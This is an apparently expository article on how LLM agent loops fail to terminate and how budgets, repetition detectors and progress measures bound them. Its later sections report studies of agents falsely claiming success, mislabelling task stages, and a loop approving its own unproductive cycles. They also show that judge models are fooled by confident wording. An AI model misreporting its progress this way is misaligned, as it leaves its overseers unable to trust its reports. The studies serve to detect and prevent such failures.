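The LiteRAG project follows the retry pattern. Its planner requests a plan from a model, ignores any parsing error and repeats the request until a plan parses correctly. An assistant published by NVIDIA follows the tool-call pattern. When the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the code adds "Respond with a real output." to the history and repeats the call, with no limit on the number of repeats.

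LangGraph programs account for 23 of the 68 failures, although LangGraph has a default limit and IAL-Scan treats framework defaults as valid bounds. A loop can bypass this limit by running inside a single node, as a loop like NVIDIA's would if a developer put it there. It would use only one super-step however many model calls it made, so the counter would never reach 25. But the researchers confirmed the failures by reading code, so some of these loops might stop at a framework limit in practice.

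### What the scan leaves out

Of the tool's 74 reports, 68 were confirmed failures, a precision of 91.9 per cent. This figure does not measure how many loops the tool missed. In all six false alarms, the loop had a limit that was hard to find in the code, such as a cap on tool calls set elsewhere in the program.

To look for loops that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues gave the same task to a coding agent and to a model that read files one at a time. Both worked on the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found at least one candidate. Together they found seven more genuine failures. The coding agent found only 50 of the 68 known ones and hit a time or error limit in 75 projects, so the absence of a reported failure is weak evidence that a project is sound. The comparison did not cover the other 6,285 repositories.

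At least 47 projects, 0.7 per cent of the total, therefore have the problem. The final filter's results also vary between runs. Three runs on the same 340 candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 41. Teams using such a tool should also read the unfiltered candidates, at least for programs that can spend money.

The study also excludes loops that are circular only in meaning, where the code has a limit but the rounds make no progress. If Norvane's review loop has a limit of five rounds, IAL-Scan treats it as covered, even if the writer alternates between "rose sharply" and "rose 9 per cent" in all five.

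### Limits inside limits

Several small limits can add up to a large one. Suppose the Norvane pipeline allows five review rounds, the writer gets 20 turns in each round, and code makes up to three attempts at each model call. The writer can then make

5 × 20 × 3 = 300

model calls, although no single limit is higher than 20. If a scheduler also runs a failed job up to three times, the total is 900.

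A run would reach the full 300 calls only if every turn failed twice and succeeded on the third attempt. If one attempt in twenty fails at random, 100 turns take about 105 calls. But failures often share a cause. For example, a model that usually gets a required format wrong at first will use extra attempts on nearly every turn.

Multiplied retries are easiest to miss when each layer of software has its own retry setting. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, the documentation for a plugin that runs LangGraph nodes on Temporal's workflow platform, shows a node with three attempts and a 30-second timeout. The plugin raises an error if the developer also sets LangGraph's own retry policy. If both policies applied and each allowed three attempts, one node could run nine times.

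A shared budget caps the total number of model calls in a run, even if the limits at each level multiply to more. Every call draws on the same allowance, including retries and calls by subagents. With an allowance of 60, the writer can make at most 60 calls. A run of five rounds with six turns each uses 30 of them, which leaves 30 for retries.

For a budget in tokens or money, code has to set the amount aside before it knows what a call will cost:

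1. Before the call, code works out the most it could cost, from the length of the input and the longest answer allowed.
2. If the budget can't cover that amount, the call doesn't happen, and the run moves to "waiting for a person".
3. Otherwise, code reserves the amount and makes the call.
4. After the call, code records the actual cost and releases the rest.

If B is the whole budget, spending plus reservations must never exceed B. This is a safety property, and the argument for it is the same as for Lamport's buffer. Two agents running in parallel could both read that $2 remains and both spend it, so checking the balance and reserving the amount have to be one indivisible step. A call that times out should keep its reservation until the provider confirms the charge, because the provider may still bill for it.

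Each subagent should get a share of the existing budget, because an agent can extend its own limit by delegating if every new subagent brings a fresh allowance. Hou and colleagues similarly recommend that framework developers set default budgets that apply across the whole feedback path, including handoffs between agents.

The smaller limits are still useful because without them the first draft could use all 60 calls and leave none for revision. Reserving a few calls or steps also helps the pipeline finish in an orderly way. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows a LangGraph graph that checks how many steps remain and returns its current state instead of ending in an error.

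### What a bound proves

A shared budget makes it possible to prove that a run ends, because each call uses up part of a finite allowance that can't fall below zero. The proof covers only loops that use the budget. A loop that checks a database every second without calling a model uses none of it, so it needs its own time limit or iteration limit. Each call also needs a timeout, and each wait for a person needs a deadline.

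The proof doesn't establish whether the work is done. Narrative's product documentation page *Max Iterations Exceeded* treats reaching the cap as an error, which it defines as using every permitted round without reaching a final answer. The example time guard in the reply to nirgi instead ends the run normally after 30 seconds with a short message, so that later software still receives a completed run. That may suit a chat window, but in a pipeline the next stage could treat a half-finished list of figures as complete.

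The record of a run should therefore include the reason it ended, and only a run that met its finishing condition should count as complete. A Norvane run that reaches the rejection limit goes to a person instead. After the fifth rejection, the run is no closer to a source for the 9 per cent figure than it was after the first. A pipeline that detected when the drafts stopped changing could have sent the run to a person sooner.

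## Detecting repetition during a run

Suppose Norvane's reviewer marks every objection as a wording problem, so no rejection sends the run back to the researcher, and the third draft is identical to the first. A limit of five rejections would still allow two more drafts and three more reviews, but a program that compared each draft with the earlier ones would detect the repetition at the third. Of the possible comparisons, testing whether two tool calls are equal takes the least compute, and using another model to compare meanings takes the most.

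### The same call with the same result

*DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat if the agent made the same tool call earlier in the run and got the same result. Write aₜ for the call at step t, oₜ for its result, and κ for a function that removes differences in formatting. Each step then has a signature

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

and step t is a repeat if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. In one recorded run, an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, so it got the same coordinates every time.

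Norvane's researcher could get stuck in a similar way:

1. Search for "Norvane logistics costs 2025": no results.
2. Search for "norvane logistics costs 2025": no results.
3. Search for "Norvane freight spending 2025": no results.

If κ ignores capitalization, the rule counts step 2 as a repeat, but it misses step 3, which asks for the same thing in different words. The rule also misses step 2 if the search tool puts the current time in its results, because then no two results match. To catch rewording, the detector described in *Module loop_detector*, the documentation for a software library, also flags a tool that returns the same result five times for different arguments. But five different searches that find nothing may be what the researcher needs to justify the entry "no source found".

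Polling, or repeatedly asking whether a job has finished, causes false alarms. If the researcher is waiting for a long document to convert, four replies of "still running" are normal, but *DeLoop* would count each one after the first as a repeat. It would not count progress replies of 40, 55 and 70 per cent, because each result is new.

Some detectors ignore the results of tool calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that hashes each call's tool name and arguments and compares the hash with those of the 20 most recent calls. This check catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. One of the agent's older safeguards counted consecutive reads, but it couldn't distinguish reading many different files from repeatedly trying to read the same missing file.

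OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, also compares only the inputs. Its *Doom-Loop Detection* therefore lets developers define what counts as the same call for each tool. They can use a setting called loopKey to compare only the fields that matter, so that a changing timestamp doesn't hide a loop, or to exempt a polling tool, which then needs its own deadline. Picking too few fields can make different calls look like a loop. For example, if the key for a search tool leaves out the page number, reading pages 1, 2 and 3 looks like repetition.

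### A hash of the shared state

A detector can also compare the state of the work rather than the calls that produced it. After each round, code hashes the shared state and checks the result against the earlier hashes. The hashes are short, so storing one for every round takes little space.

The hash should cover the Norvane draft's text, the list of figures with their sources, and the mark on each figure. If it covered only the text, it would flag a repeat when the draft stayed the same but the researcher had found a new source. It should leave out timestamps, the version number that each new draft gets, and the counter that each rejection raises, because a hash that included these would never repeat.

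Computed when each draft reaches the reviewer, the hashes might look like this:

| Draft | Disputed wording | Reviewer's objection | Hash | Earlier match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "rose sharply" | Too vague | 3fa1 | – |
| 2 | "rose 9 per cent" | No source | b07c | – |
| 3 | "rose sharply" | Too vague | 3fa1 | Draft 1 |
| 4 | "rose 9 per cent" | No source | b07c | Draft 2 |
| 5 | "rose sharply" | Too vague | 3fa1 | Drafts 1 and 3 |

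The match at draft 3 comes after only two rejections. A simpler rule that compares each hash only with the ones just before it would find nothing here, because the wording changes every time. That rule suits an agent facing a screen that doesn't respond. zeptoclaw, an open-source assistant, keeps the last eight screen hashes and has a threshold of three unchanged screens.

A repeated state doesn't prove that the run will loop forever, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The writer may also have restored an old sentence for a good reason, such as an error in the new one. Code can allow for this by waiting for a second return to the same state before acting. It should also suspend the check while the run waits for a person, because the shared state doesn't change during that time.

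Hashing doesn't catch repetition when the wording changes. If draft 3 replaces "rose sharply" with "increased steeply", it gets a new hash even though the objection is the same.

### Cycles of two or more states

To avoid flagging a single return, a detector can require the whole cycle to repeat. Let hₜ be the hash at round t. A cycle of p states has occurred m times in a row if

hᵢ = hᵢ₋ₚ for every i from t − (m − 1)p + 1 to t

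For two copies of a two-state cycle, this means hₜ = hₜ₋₂ and hₜ₋₁ = hₜ₋₃. In the Norvane run, that happens at draft 4. If the rule required three copies, it would fire at draft 6, but the rejection limit ends the loop before then. A builder has to choose m small enough for the detector to fire before the loop reaches its own limit.

A rule for alternation misses longer cycles, such as three wordings repeated in turn, so the code has to check for several cycle lengths. The record length also limits which cycles it can detect. For example, an alarm that requires three matching calls within the last 20 can't catch a cycle of more than nine calls.

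OpenRouter's counting method has a similar gap. A tool's streak resets when its inputs change, but not when the agent calls other tools in between. Streaks therefore build up for both tools when an agent alternates between them with fixed inputs, but no streak builds up when it alternates between two searches with the same tool.

Polling can also produce false alarms here, because an agent waiting for a job to finish is right to alternate between checking the job's status and waiting.

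There is little evidence on how much such rules help. *Building a Browser Agent That Doesn't Get Stuck*, a blog post drafted by a language model, reports that oscillation detection added 3 percentage points on a 50-task benchmark, which is equivalent to 1.5 tasks.

### The stuck detector in OpenHands

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, combines several of these rules in a detector that is on by default. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* lists five patterns:

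| Pattern | Documented threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action produces the same result | 4 times |
| The same action produces an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without user input or meaningful progress | 3 in a row |
| Two action–result pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
| The context window overflows repeatedly | None given |

Developers can change the first four thresholds. The fourth is worth testing before relying on it, because an earlier version of OpenHands' code looked for alternation in only the last six steps, or three cycles.

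The detector ignores identifiers and usage metrics and compares actions by tool name, content and "thought", the text in which the model explains what it is about to do. An agent can therefore run the same command four times without triggering the first rule if it words its explanation differently each time. Results count as equal if they have the same content and come from the same tool. The earlier code compared the results of shell commands only by the command and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, so a job that reported 40 per cent and later 80 per cent would have looked unchanged. The newer comparison avoids that false alarm, but it misses a loop if the output includes a timestamp that changes with each run.

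According to OpenHands' reference pages, the detector scans only a limited number of recent events after the last user message. It can halt the run when it finds a pattern. The three final statuses are "finished", "error" and "stuck", so software that calls OpenHands can tell a stuck run from a completed one.

In a GitHub discussion, CLFutureX (2025) proposed an extra rule for models that make several tool calls in one response, because the detector didn't group such calls. A reviewer replied that the existing rules and thresholds came from cases the developers had run into, and that the best models hardly get stuck any more. The reviewer gave no figures and asked for a log of a real case. Better models probably do repeat failed commands less often, but using a better model as the writer would not end the Norvane loop, because it still wouldn't have a source.

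### Loops between two agents

"Livelock" usually refers to several agents, such as the two robots in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) that both back away to let each other pass. Some papers, such as *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), use the term for a single agent that repeats its tool calls.

A counter on each agent can't detect this kind of loop. A limit on the writer's turns per draft resets after every rejection. If the count carried over between drafts, at six turns per draft it would reach 30 after five rejected drafts of the same paragraph, but also after five different finished paragraphs.

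*When Agents Share a Channel* reports that in AutoGen's group conversations, agents that have finished a task can go on thanking each other indefinitely without writing the phrase that ends the conversation. AutoGen can limit how many times in a row an agent replies without human input, but users report that the loops continue when the counter resets.

Testing agents one at a time doesn't reveal the problem either. tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (2026) describes specialist agents that pass a case around in circles. The billing agent handles billing questions well and the support agent handles service questions well, so both pass their tests. But the circulating case involves both subjects, and neither team has written a test for it.

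A detector that scans one agent's history may fail for the same reason as the counter. OpenHands turns text sent to an agent into a user message. If a pipeline sends rejections this way, each one restarts the scan, and the detector never has two drafts to compare.

The shared state does contain the evidence, because both agents change it and it outlasts their separate runs. In the table of drafts above, neither agent has exceeded a limit, but the hash of draft 3 matches that of draft 1. When a case passes between specialist agents, code can attach a list of the agents that have handled it and a hash of the facts known at each handoff. If the case returns to the billing agent with new facts, the transfer was useful, but if the facts are the same, the agents are probably looping. Internet routers use a cruder version of this idea. Each packet carries a counter that every router lowers by one,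 and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero.

Heartbeats, the regular signals an agent sends to show that it is running, don't detect livelock because both agents are running. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) adds a progress counter, and its server marks an agent as stalled if the counter stays the same for too long. This catches an agent whose main loop has frozen while another thread keeps sending heartbeats, but it would miss Norvane's writer if every new draft raised the counter.

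Some livelocks never return to an earlier state. The robots in the thesis can keep making avoidance manoeuvres without repeating a position, and Norvane's writer could find a new vague phrase for every draft. Detecting a loop whose steps are all different requires a measure of progress.

### Similar meaning in different words

Text similarity is a middle option between exact matching and comparing meanings. *AgentLoop* (2026) groups planned tool calls by tool, sorts their arguments, and then scores how similar two successive plans are. Its alarm thresholds are fixed settings with no theoretical basis.

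An *embedding* goes further. It is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, used embeddings to decide when a writer and a critic should stop revising an answer. If eₜ is the embedding of draft t, the distance between successive drafts is

dₜ = 1 − (eₜ · eₜ₋₁) / (‖eₜ‖ ‖eₜ₋₁‖)

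The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The distance dₜ is 0 if they point in the same direction and can be at most 2. The loop stops when dₜ stays below 0.06 for two consecutive rounds, or after six rounds at the latest. Shrivastava first claimed that such a loop must converge on a fixed answer, but withdrew the claim for lack of proof. Only the six-round cap guarantees that the loop ends.

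One of the questions was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, to which the correct answer is no. A judge model scored each draft between 0 and 1:

| Round | Words | Distance dₜ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 | Continue |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 | Continue |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 | Continue, first distance below 0.06 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 | Stop, second distance below 0.06 |

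The rule saved two rounds, but by the time it stopped the run, the answer to a yes-or-no question had grown to ten times its original length. The distance did not indicate that this was a problem.

### The test on 60 questions

Shrivastava used difficult questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one text, with 20 for choosing the thresholds and 60 for the test. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model served as writer, critic and judge. For each question, the program generated all six drafts once and then worked out where each stopping rule would have ended the loop. Because all the rules used the same drafts, random differences in the writing couldn't favour one of them.

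The score combines four measures, including whether the answer is faithful to the source texts and relevant to the question. Six rounds gave an average of 0.670.

| Stopping rule | Mean rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval | 6.00 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Always three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
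| Distance, critic and judge | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved 38 per cent of the tokens, and the test detected no loss of quality (p = 0.81), but that doesn't show there was none. Shrivastava also ran a non-inferiority test, which couldn't rule out a loss of 0.02 or more because the judge's scores varied too much. The rule that added a judge stopped sooner on average but used 2.3 times as many tokens as the six-round loop, because it called the judge after every draft. The critic never ended a loop early, so a pipeline that relied on its approval would have run to the cap every time.

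A fixed limit of three rounds saved more than the distance rule, also with no measured loss. Stopping after the first draft saved 86 per cent, scored slightly higher than six rounds and did pass the non-inferiority test. The task barely needed a loop, so it can't show whether the distance rule stops a useful loop at the right time. The rule also had little to distinguish, since 80 per cent of the distances were below the threshold. Shrivastava suggests testing on longer texts, where later drafts can add something.

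The last row of the table is an *oracle*, a rule that picks the highest of all the scores, using information no running pipeline would have. Shrivastava takes its gain of 0.115 as evidence that a much better draft often exists, if a program could find it. But the oracle uses the same noisy score to choose a draft and to measure its quality, so part of the gain comes from picking drafts that the judge happened to overrate. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest score would still produce a gain of about 0.115. The actual errors may be smaller or correlated, so some of the gain may be real. Scoring the chosen drafts with a second, independent judge would help separate real improvement from the first judge's errors.

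For Norvane, the distance rule could stop the writer too early or fail to stop it at all. If code embeds the whole report, changing one phrase hardly moves the embedding, so the rule may stop a writer who is usefully correcting one paragraph at a time. Changing $48 million to $53 million may also barely change the embedding. If code embeds only the disputed sentence, the distance between "rose sharply" and "rose 9 per cent" may never fall below the threshold. Comparing each draft with the one two rounds earlier would help, even if the writer had changed "rose sharply" to "increased steeply". The 0.06 threshold would need new tests, because it comes from short answers to factual questions.

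### Responding to a detected loop

Stopping the run is the simplest response to a loop, but it throws away work that a smaller correction might have saved. The right correction depends on what keeps the loop going.

| Response | Suitable when | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it has repeated | Another action is available and the repeats do no harm | The model may ignore the message |
| Forbid the repeated action | The action is expensive, or can't succeed until something changes | The model may look for a slightly different version |
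| Go back to an earlier state | A wrong turn or a history full of failed attempts keeps causing the repetition | The run may repeat the same path |
| Ask a person | Information or authority is missing, or two instructions conflict | The run has to wait |

OpenRouter lets developers set increasingly severe responses to repetition. With the recommended settings, the software records a repeat at a streak of 2, blocks the call at 3 and ends the run at 6. A blocked call returns an error explaining why, so the model can try something else. Developers can also add a warning to the model or have a stronger model take the next turn. Blocking calls without ending the run can create a new loop, in which the model keeps requesting the blocked call. The software can't block repeated text, because the model has already written it.

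A warning should name the repeated action and its result. "You have searched for this three times and found nothing" gives the model more information than "you appear to be stuck". But a warning would do little to help Norvane's writer without a source. The control logic can forbid a return to either wording until the list of figures changes, and send the draft to the researcher. The ban has to end when a source is found, or it will block the correct sentence.

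Going back to an earlier step helps only if something is different the second time. The browser agent in *Building a Browser Agent That Doesn't Get Stuck* scrolls to the top, presses Escape, reloads the page and then goes directly to an address, trying each once. If none works, a separate model decides whether to suggest something new or give up. A Norvane run that returned to the analyst's stage would need a note that both wordings had failed, or the writer would probably produce them again.

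If the researcher also finds no source, the pipeline should send the question to a human editor, along with both objections and the searches already made. The editor can supply the figure, accept "rose sharply" or cut the sentence. No agent has the authority to do either of the last two.

All of these responses come too late for an action that must not happen twice. The first OpenHands rule triggers only after four identical actions with four identical results, so an agent stuck repeating an invoice payment will have paid four times before the detector reacts. Such an action needs a check before the second attempt, for example an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a request it has already carried out.

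## Measuring whether the work is advancing

A *progress measure* is a quantity computed from the state that must improve if the task is advancing. It can therefore help detect a loop even when no two drafts match. The strictest kind comes from proofs that programs terminate.

### A value that can't fall forever

A *ranking function* gives every state of a program a value that falls with each pass through a loop. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, define it by two conditions. For every pass from a state s to the next state s′,

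f(s) ≥ 0 and f(s) > f(s′)

The progress measure has to take values that can't keep decreasing forever, such as whole numbers from 0 up. Fractions don't work, because a sequence like 1, ½, ¼ can keep falling without ever reaching 0. If the measure starts at 12 and each pass of the loop lowers it to a smaller whole number, it can fall at most 12 times, so the loop has to end.

A single number is often too simple to measure progress. Li and colleagues give the example of a loop that runs while x > 0. Each pass subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. Starting from x = 3 and y = −2, x takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 0. It rises before it falls, so x alone is not a ranking function.

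An ordered list solves this. Let the first entry be 1 − y while y is 0 or less, and 0 after that. Let the second entry be x. Lists compare like words in a dictionary, so the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal. The run then gives

(3, 3), (2, 5), (1, 6), (0, 6), (0, 5), (0, 3), (0, 0)

Each list is lower than the one before, even when x rises. A list of fixed length can't keep falling forever, because the first entry can fall only a limited number of times, and the second can fall only a limited number of times while the first stays the same.

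### An ordered list for the Norvane report

For the Norvane pipeline, the list can have four entries:

- D, the number of times the run may still discover new work
- R, the number of open requirements, here cost categories without an accepted paragraph
- F, the number of checks that the draft fails, including the reviewer's unresolved objections
- I, the number of idle steps the run may still take

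After each step, code recomputes R and F and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the step added or reopened a requirement, D falls by 1. R and F take their new values, and I returns to 3.
2. If the step closed a requirement, R falls. F may rise, and I returns to 3.
3. If fewer checks fail than before, F falls and I returns to 3.
4. In all other cases I falls by 1. If the step left more checks failing, code also discards the change.

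If a rule would take D or I below 0, the run goes to a person.

| Step | What happens | D | R | F | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Starting position | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | The writer corrects a figure in the wrong unit | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | The paragraph on staff costs passes, but it makes a total elsewhere wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | The researcher learns of a factory closure, which adds two cost categories | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
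| 4 | The writer corrects the total | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | "Rose sharply" becomes "rose 9 per cent", and a new objection replaces the old one | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | The writer restores "rose sharply" | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | The writer restores "rose 9 per cent" | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Outstanding work, R + F, stays at 4 in step 2 and jumps to 6 in step 3. A rule that required this total to fall at every step would have stopped the run while it was doing useful work. The ordered list falls in step 2 because closing a requirement outweighs a new failing check, and in step 3 because a discovery uses up one of a fixed number of allowed discoveries. From step 5 the work loops and only the idle allowance falls. The next idle step sends the run to a person.

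The same happens with longer loops. A run that loops must return R and F to earlier values. If no step adds or reopens a requirement, the pair (R, F) can never rise under the rules, so every step in the loop must be idle and I runs out. If the reviewer accepts the energy paragraph and later reopens it, R goes from 4 to 3 and back to 4, but D drops from 1 to 0 and never recovers. A second reopening would send the run to a person.

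Code reduces one of the two allowances whenever the work itself hasn't improved, so the list has to fall however the models behave. But it could take many steps. If R never exceeds 12 and F never exceeds 10, there are 3 × 13 × 11 × 4 = 1,716 possible lists, so a run could in theory take 1,715 steps. The bounds on calls and money therefore stay in place as a last resort. Hou and colleagues note that LangChain warns against disabling its iteration cap.

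### When progress is only an average

Agents often lose ground before they gain it. A probabilistic version of the ranking function allows this, as long as the value falls on average. Write Vₜ for the value after t steps, and suppose that V is never negative. If, at every step before the task is finished, the expected next value given everything so far is at most Vₜ − e, for some fixed e > 0, then the expected number of steps T satisfies

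E[T] ≤ V₀ / e

*Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) defines such a value as a *ranking supermartingale*, and *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2021) states the bound as a lemma. Intuitively, each step uses up at least e of the value on average, and only V₀ is available.

Suppose 12 items are outstanding, and each step closes one with probability 0.6, adds one with probability 0.2 and otherwise changes nothing. The number outstanding falls by an average of 0.4 per step, so the expected number of steps to clear them all is at most 12 / 0.4 = 30. Some runs will take longer, but by Markov's inequality at most one in ten will take 300 steps or more. According to *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024), the chance of a very long run shrinks exponentially if a single step can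 change the value being tracked only by a limited amount.

For a program that flips coins, e can be calculated from the probabilities written in the code. Nobody has written down such probabilities for a language model, and they shift with the prompt, the history and the model version. The condition must also hold in every state the run can reach. It fails when Norvane's writer has no source for the energy figure, because the expected fall is then 0, however quickly the earlier items closed. An average from past runs can help a builder notice an unusually slow run, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum expected fall for the next step. Shrivastava likewise only measured how often the distances between drafts shrank in every round.

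### Progress reports from the model

If the writer can mark its own requirements as closed, it can lower R without finishing the report. Li and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had a language model propose ranking functions. They used a separate verifier, which first checked that the model hadn't altered the program to make the proof easier, then decided whether each function was valid. They proved termination for 333 of 358 test programs this way.

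Many agent frameworks have no such separation and let the model's own signal help decide whether to continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (*The Unreliable Progress Bar*, 2026) tested how accurate these signals are. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and told each model to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They determined the correct label with code that replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The state doesn't show whether an agent is still gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either label until the state first changed.

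GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labelled the task's stage correctly at least 90 per cent of the time before the first change and at least 87 per cent of the time after completion, but only 6 to 12 per cent of the time in between. Across the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, most of the wrong labels named a stage the task had already left, but 10 to 18 per cent claimed completion too early. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle but only 48 per cent of the time after completion, when its wrong labels reported unfinished work. Astra's figures here ignore a formatting fault that made the original parser reject every label because the model wrapped its replies in JSON.

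A pipeline that relies on such labels could therefore stop one model too early and keep another running after the work is done. In one run, the model declared the task done when a customer's connection had reached only 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

Handoffs may make false reports of completion more common. In separate scripted tests of nine models, Wang, Wang and Wu removed a tool the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The rate of false reports rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent, although the task was equally unfinished in both cases. The test made both changes together, so it doesn't separate their effects, but a pipeline creates similar conditions whenever it gives the next step to another agent. Models in these scripted tests also often gave no report at all, and changing the prompt didn't solve the wider reporting problem.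 A reminder raised the share of correct reports by at most 9.3 percentage points, and even telling the model the true stage made little difference for most models.

### False success

Underreporting progress wastes steps, but an agent that overreports its progress can end the run with the work undone. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this *false success* and looked for it in 9,876 recorded τ²-bench runs by eight models. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36 per cent of failures and 6 per cent of all runs), the agent's last message claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that the database didn't contain.

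The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani found a higher rate on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 75.8 per cent were marked "success". This figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o and leaves out two agent designs that always record success. In a typical false success, the agent read a lot of data and changed nothing. Code can catch some of these runs by requiring at least one successful write whenever the task calls for a change.

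Asking another model to judge the run helped little. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best of five judge models reached 0.64 on τ²-bench, where guessing gives 0.5, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise that score. The judges tended to take confident wording as evidence of completion. They included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

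A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag 10 per cent of the runs for review, the classifier found 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge found 13 per cent. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to between 0.67 and 0.70 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. It can help a person choose which runs to inspect, but it is too unreliable to decide on its own whether a run is complete.

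The difference between domains may be the most useful clue for a builder. False success made up 45 per cent of failures in airline tasks and about 47 per cent in retail, but only 3 per cent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani doesn't claim that this check caused the difference, because telecom was the only domain with such a check and had just 15 cases.

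### The sign-up page experiment

An *in-band evaluator* reads only what the agent produced. An *out-of-band evaluator* reads the outside system that the task is meant to change, through a channel the agent can't write to. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared the two using the same agent, tools and task.

The agent's task was to edit a website so that more visitors signed up. It could change the landing page, the steps of the sign-up process and the marketing text. A simulator computed the probability that a visitor would sign up from four features of the deployed site: whether it had a clear call to action, the size of the page, the number of steps in the sign-up process and the length of the text. It then counted the sign-ups among a fixed group of simulated visitors. The random numbers stayed the same throughout a run, so a change that made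 the site worse couldn't appear to improve it by chance.

The agent and the simulator ran in separate containers on networks with no route between them, and the simulator could read the website but not write to it. Before each run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string from the simulator. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

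Three evaluators took turns deciding whether to keep a change:

- The *self-report* evaluator accepted any change for which the agent edited files and gave a reason.
- The *judge* was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the differences from the deployed version and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups.
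- The *out-of-band* evaluator accepted a change only if the simulator counted more sign-ups than before.

The software restored the last accepted version after a rejection. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| | Self-report | Judge | Out-of-band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted per run | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Accepted changes that brought no gain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
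| Useless or harmful changes accepted | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Real improvements accepted | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Highest number of sign-ups | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Final number of sign-ups | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56 per cent of them brought none, and in this task every change that didn't help made the results worse. In the first self-report run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and then 104 as the agent removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the page. It then added social proof, an extra email field and a testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 98, 97 and then 91, but the agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

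The judge blocked many harmful changes, but 44 per cent of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups. It approved a new header section and a list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23. It also rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it flagged their links as broken. Park and Choi argue that the judge had information about the size of the page but not about how much size mattered to these visitors.

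They tested this explanation with a second task, in which the website had to meet five visible requirements, such as an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes on this task, but in an earlier version that cut off part of its input, 17 per cent of the changes it accepted had brought no gain. Self-report still accepted every change, and half of them achieved nothing.

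Out-of-band evaluation both blocked bad changes and told the agent how many sign-ups each change had gained or lost. To separate the effects, Park and Choi ran a version that returned only "accepted" or "rejected". It ended with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 for the version with numbers. Most of the benefit seems to come from blocking bad changes, but the numbers may still help, since each version had three runs and the results overlapped.

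### The loop that accepted its own analysis

Park and Choi ran the experiment because of an agent loop they had seen operate a real consumer website for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop judged its own work, and a cycle counted as complete if it produced a new way of analysing the situation. The loop accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero.

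The agent noticed the stagnation, but its analysis of the stagnation counted as a new analysis, so the cycle passed. When an external evaluator began to require real results, the agent switched from analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles. This is a single anonymous case without a comparison group, and Park and Choi present it only as the motivation for their experiment.

### How much the experiment supports

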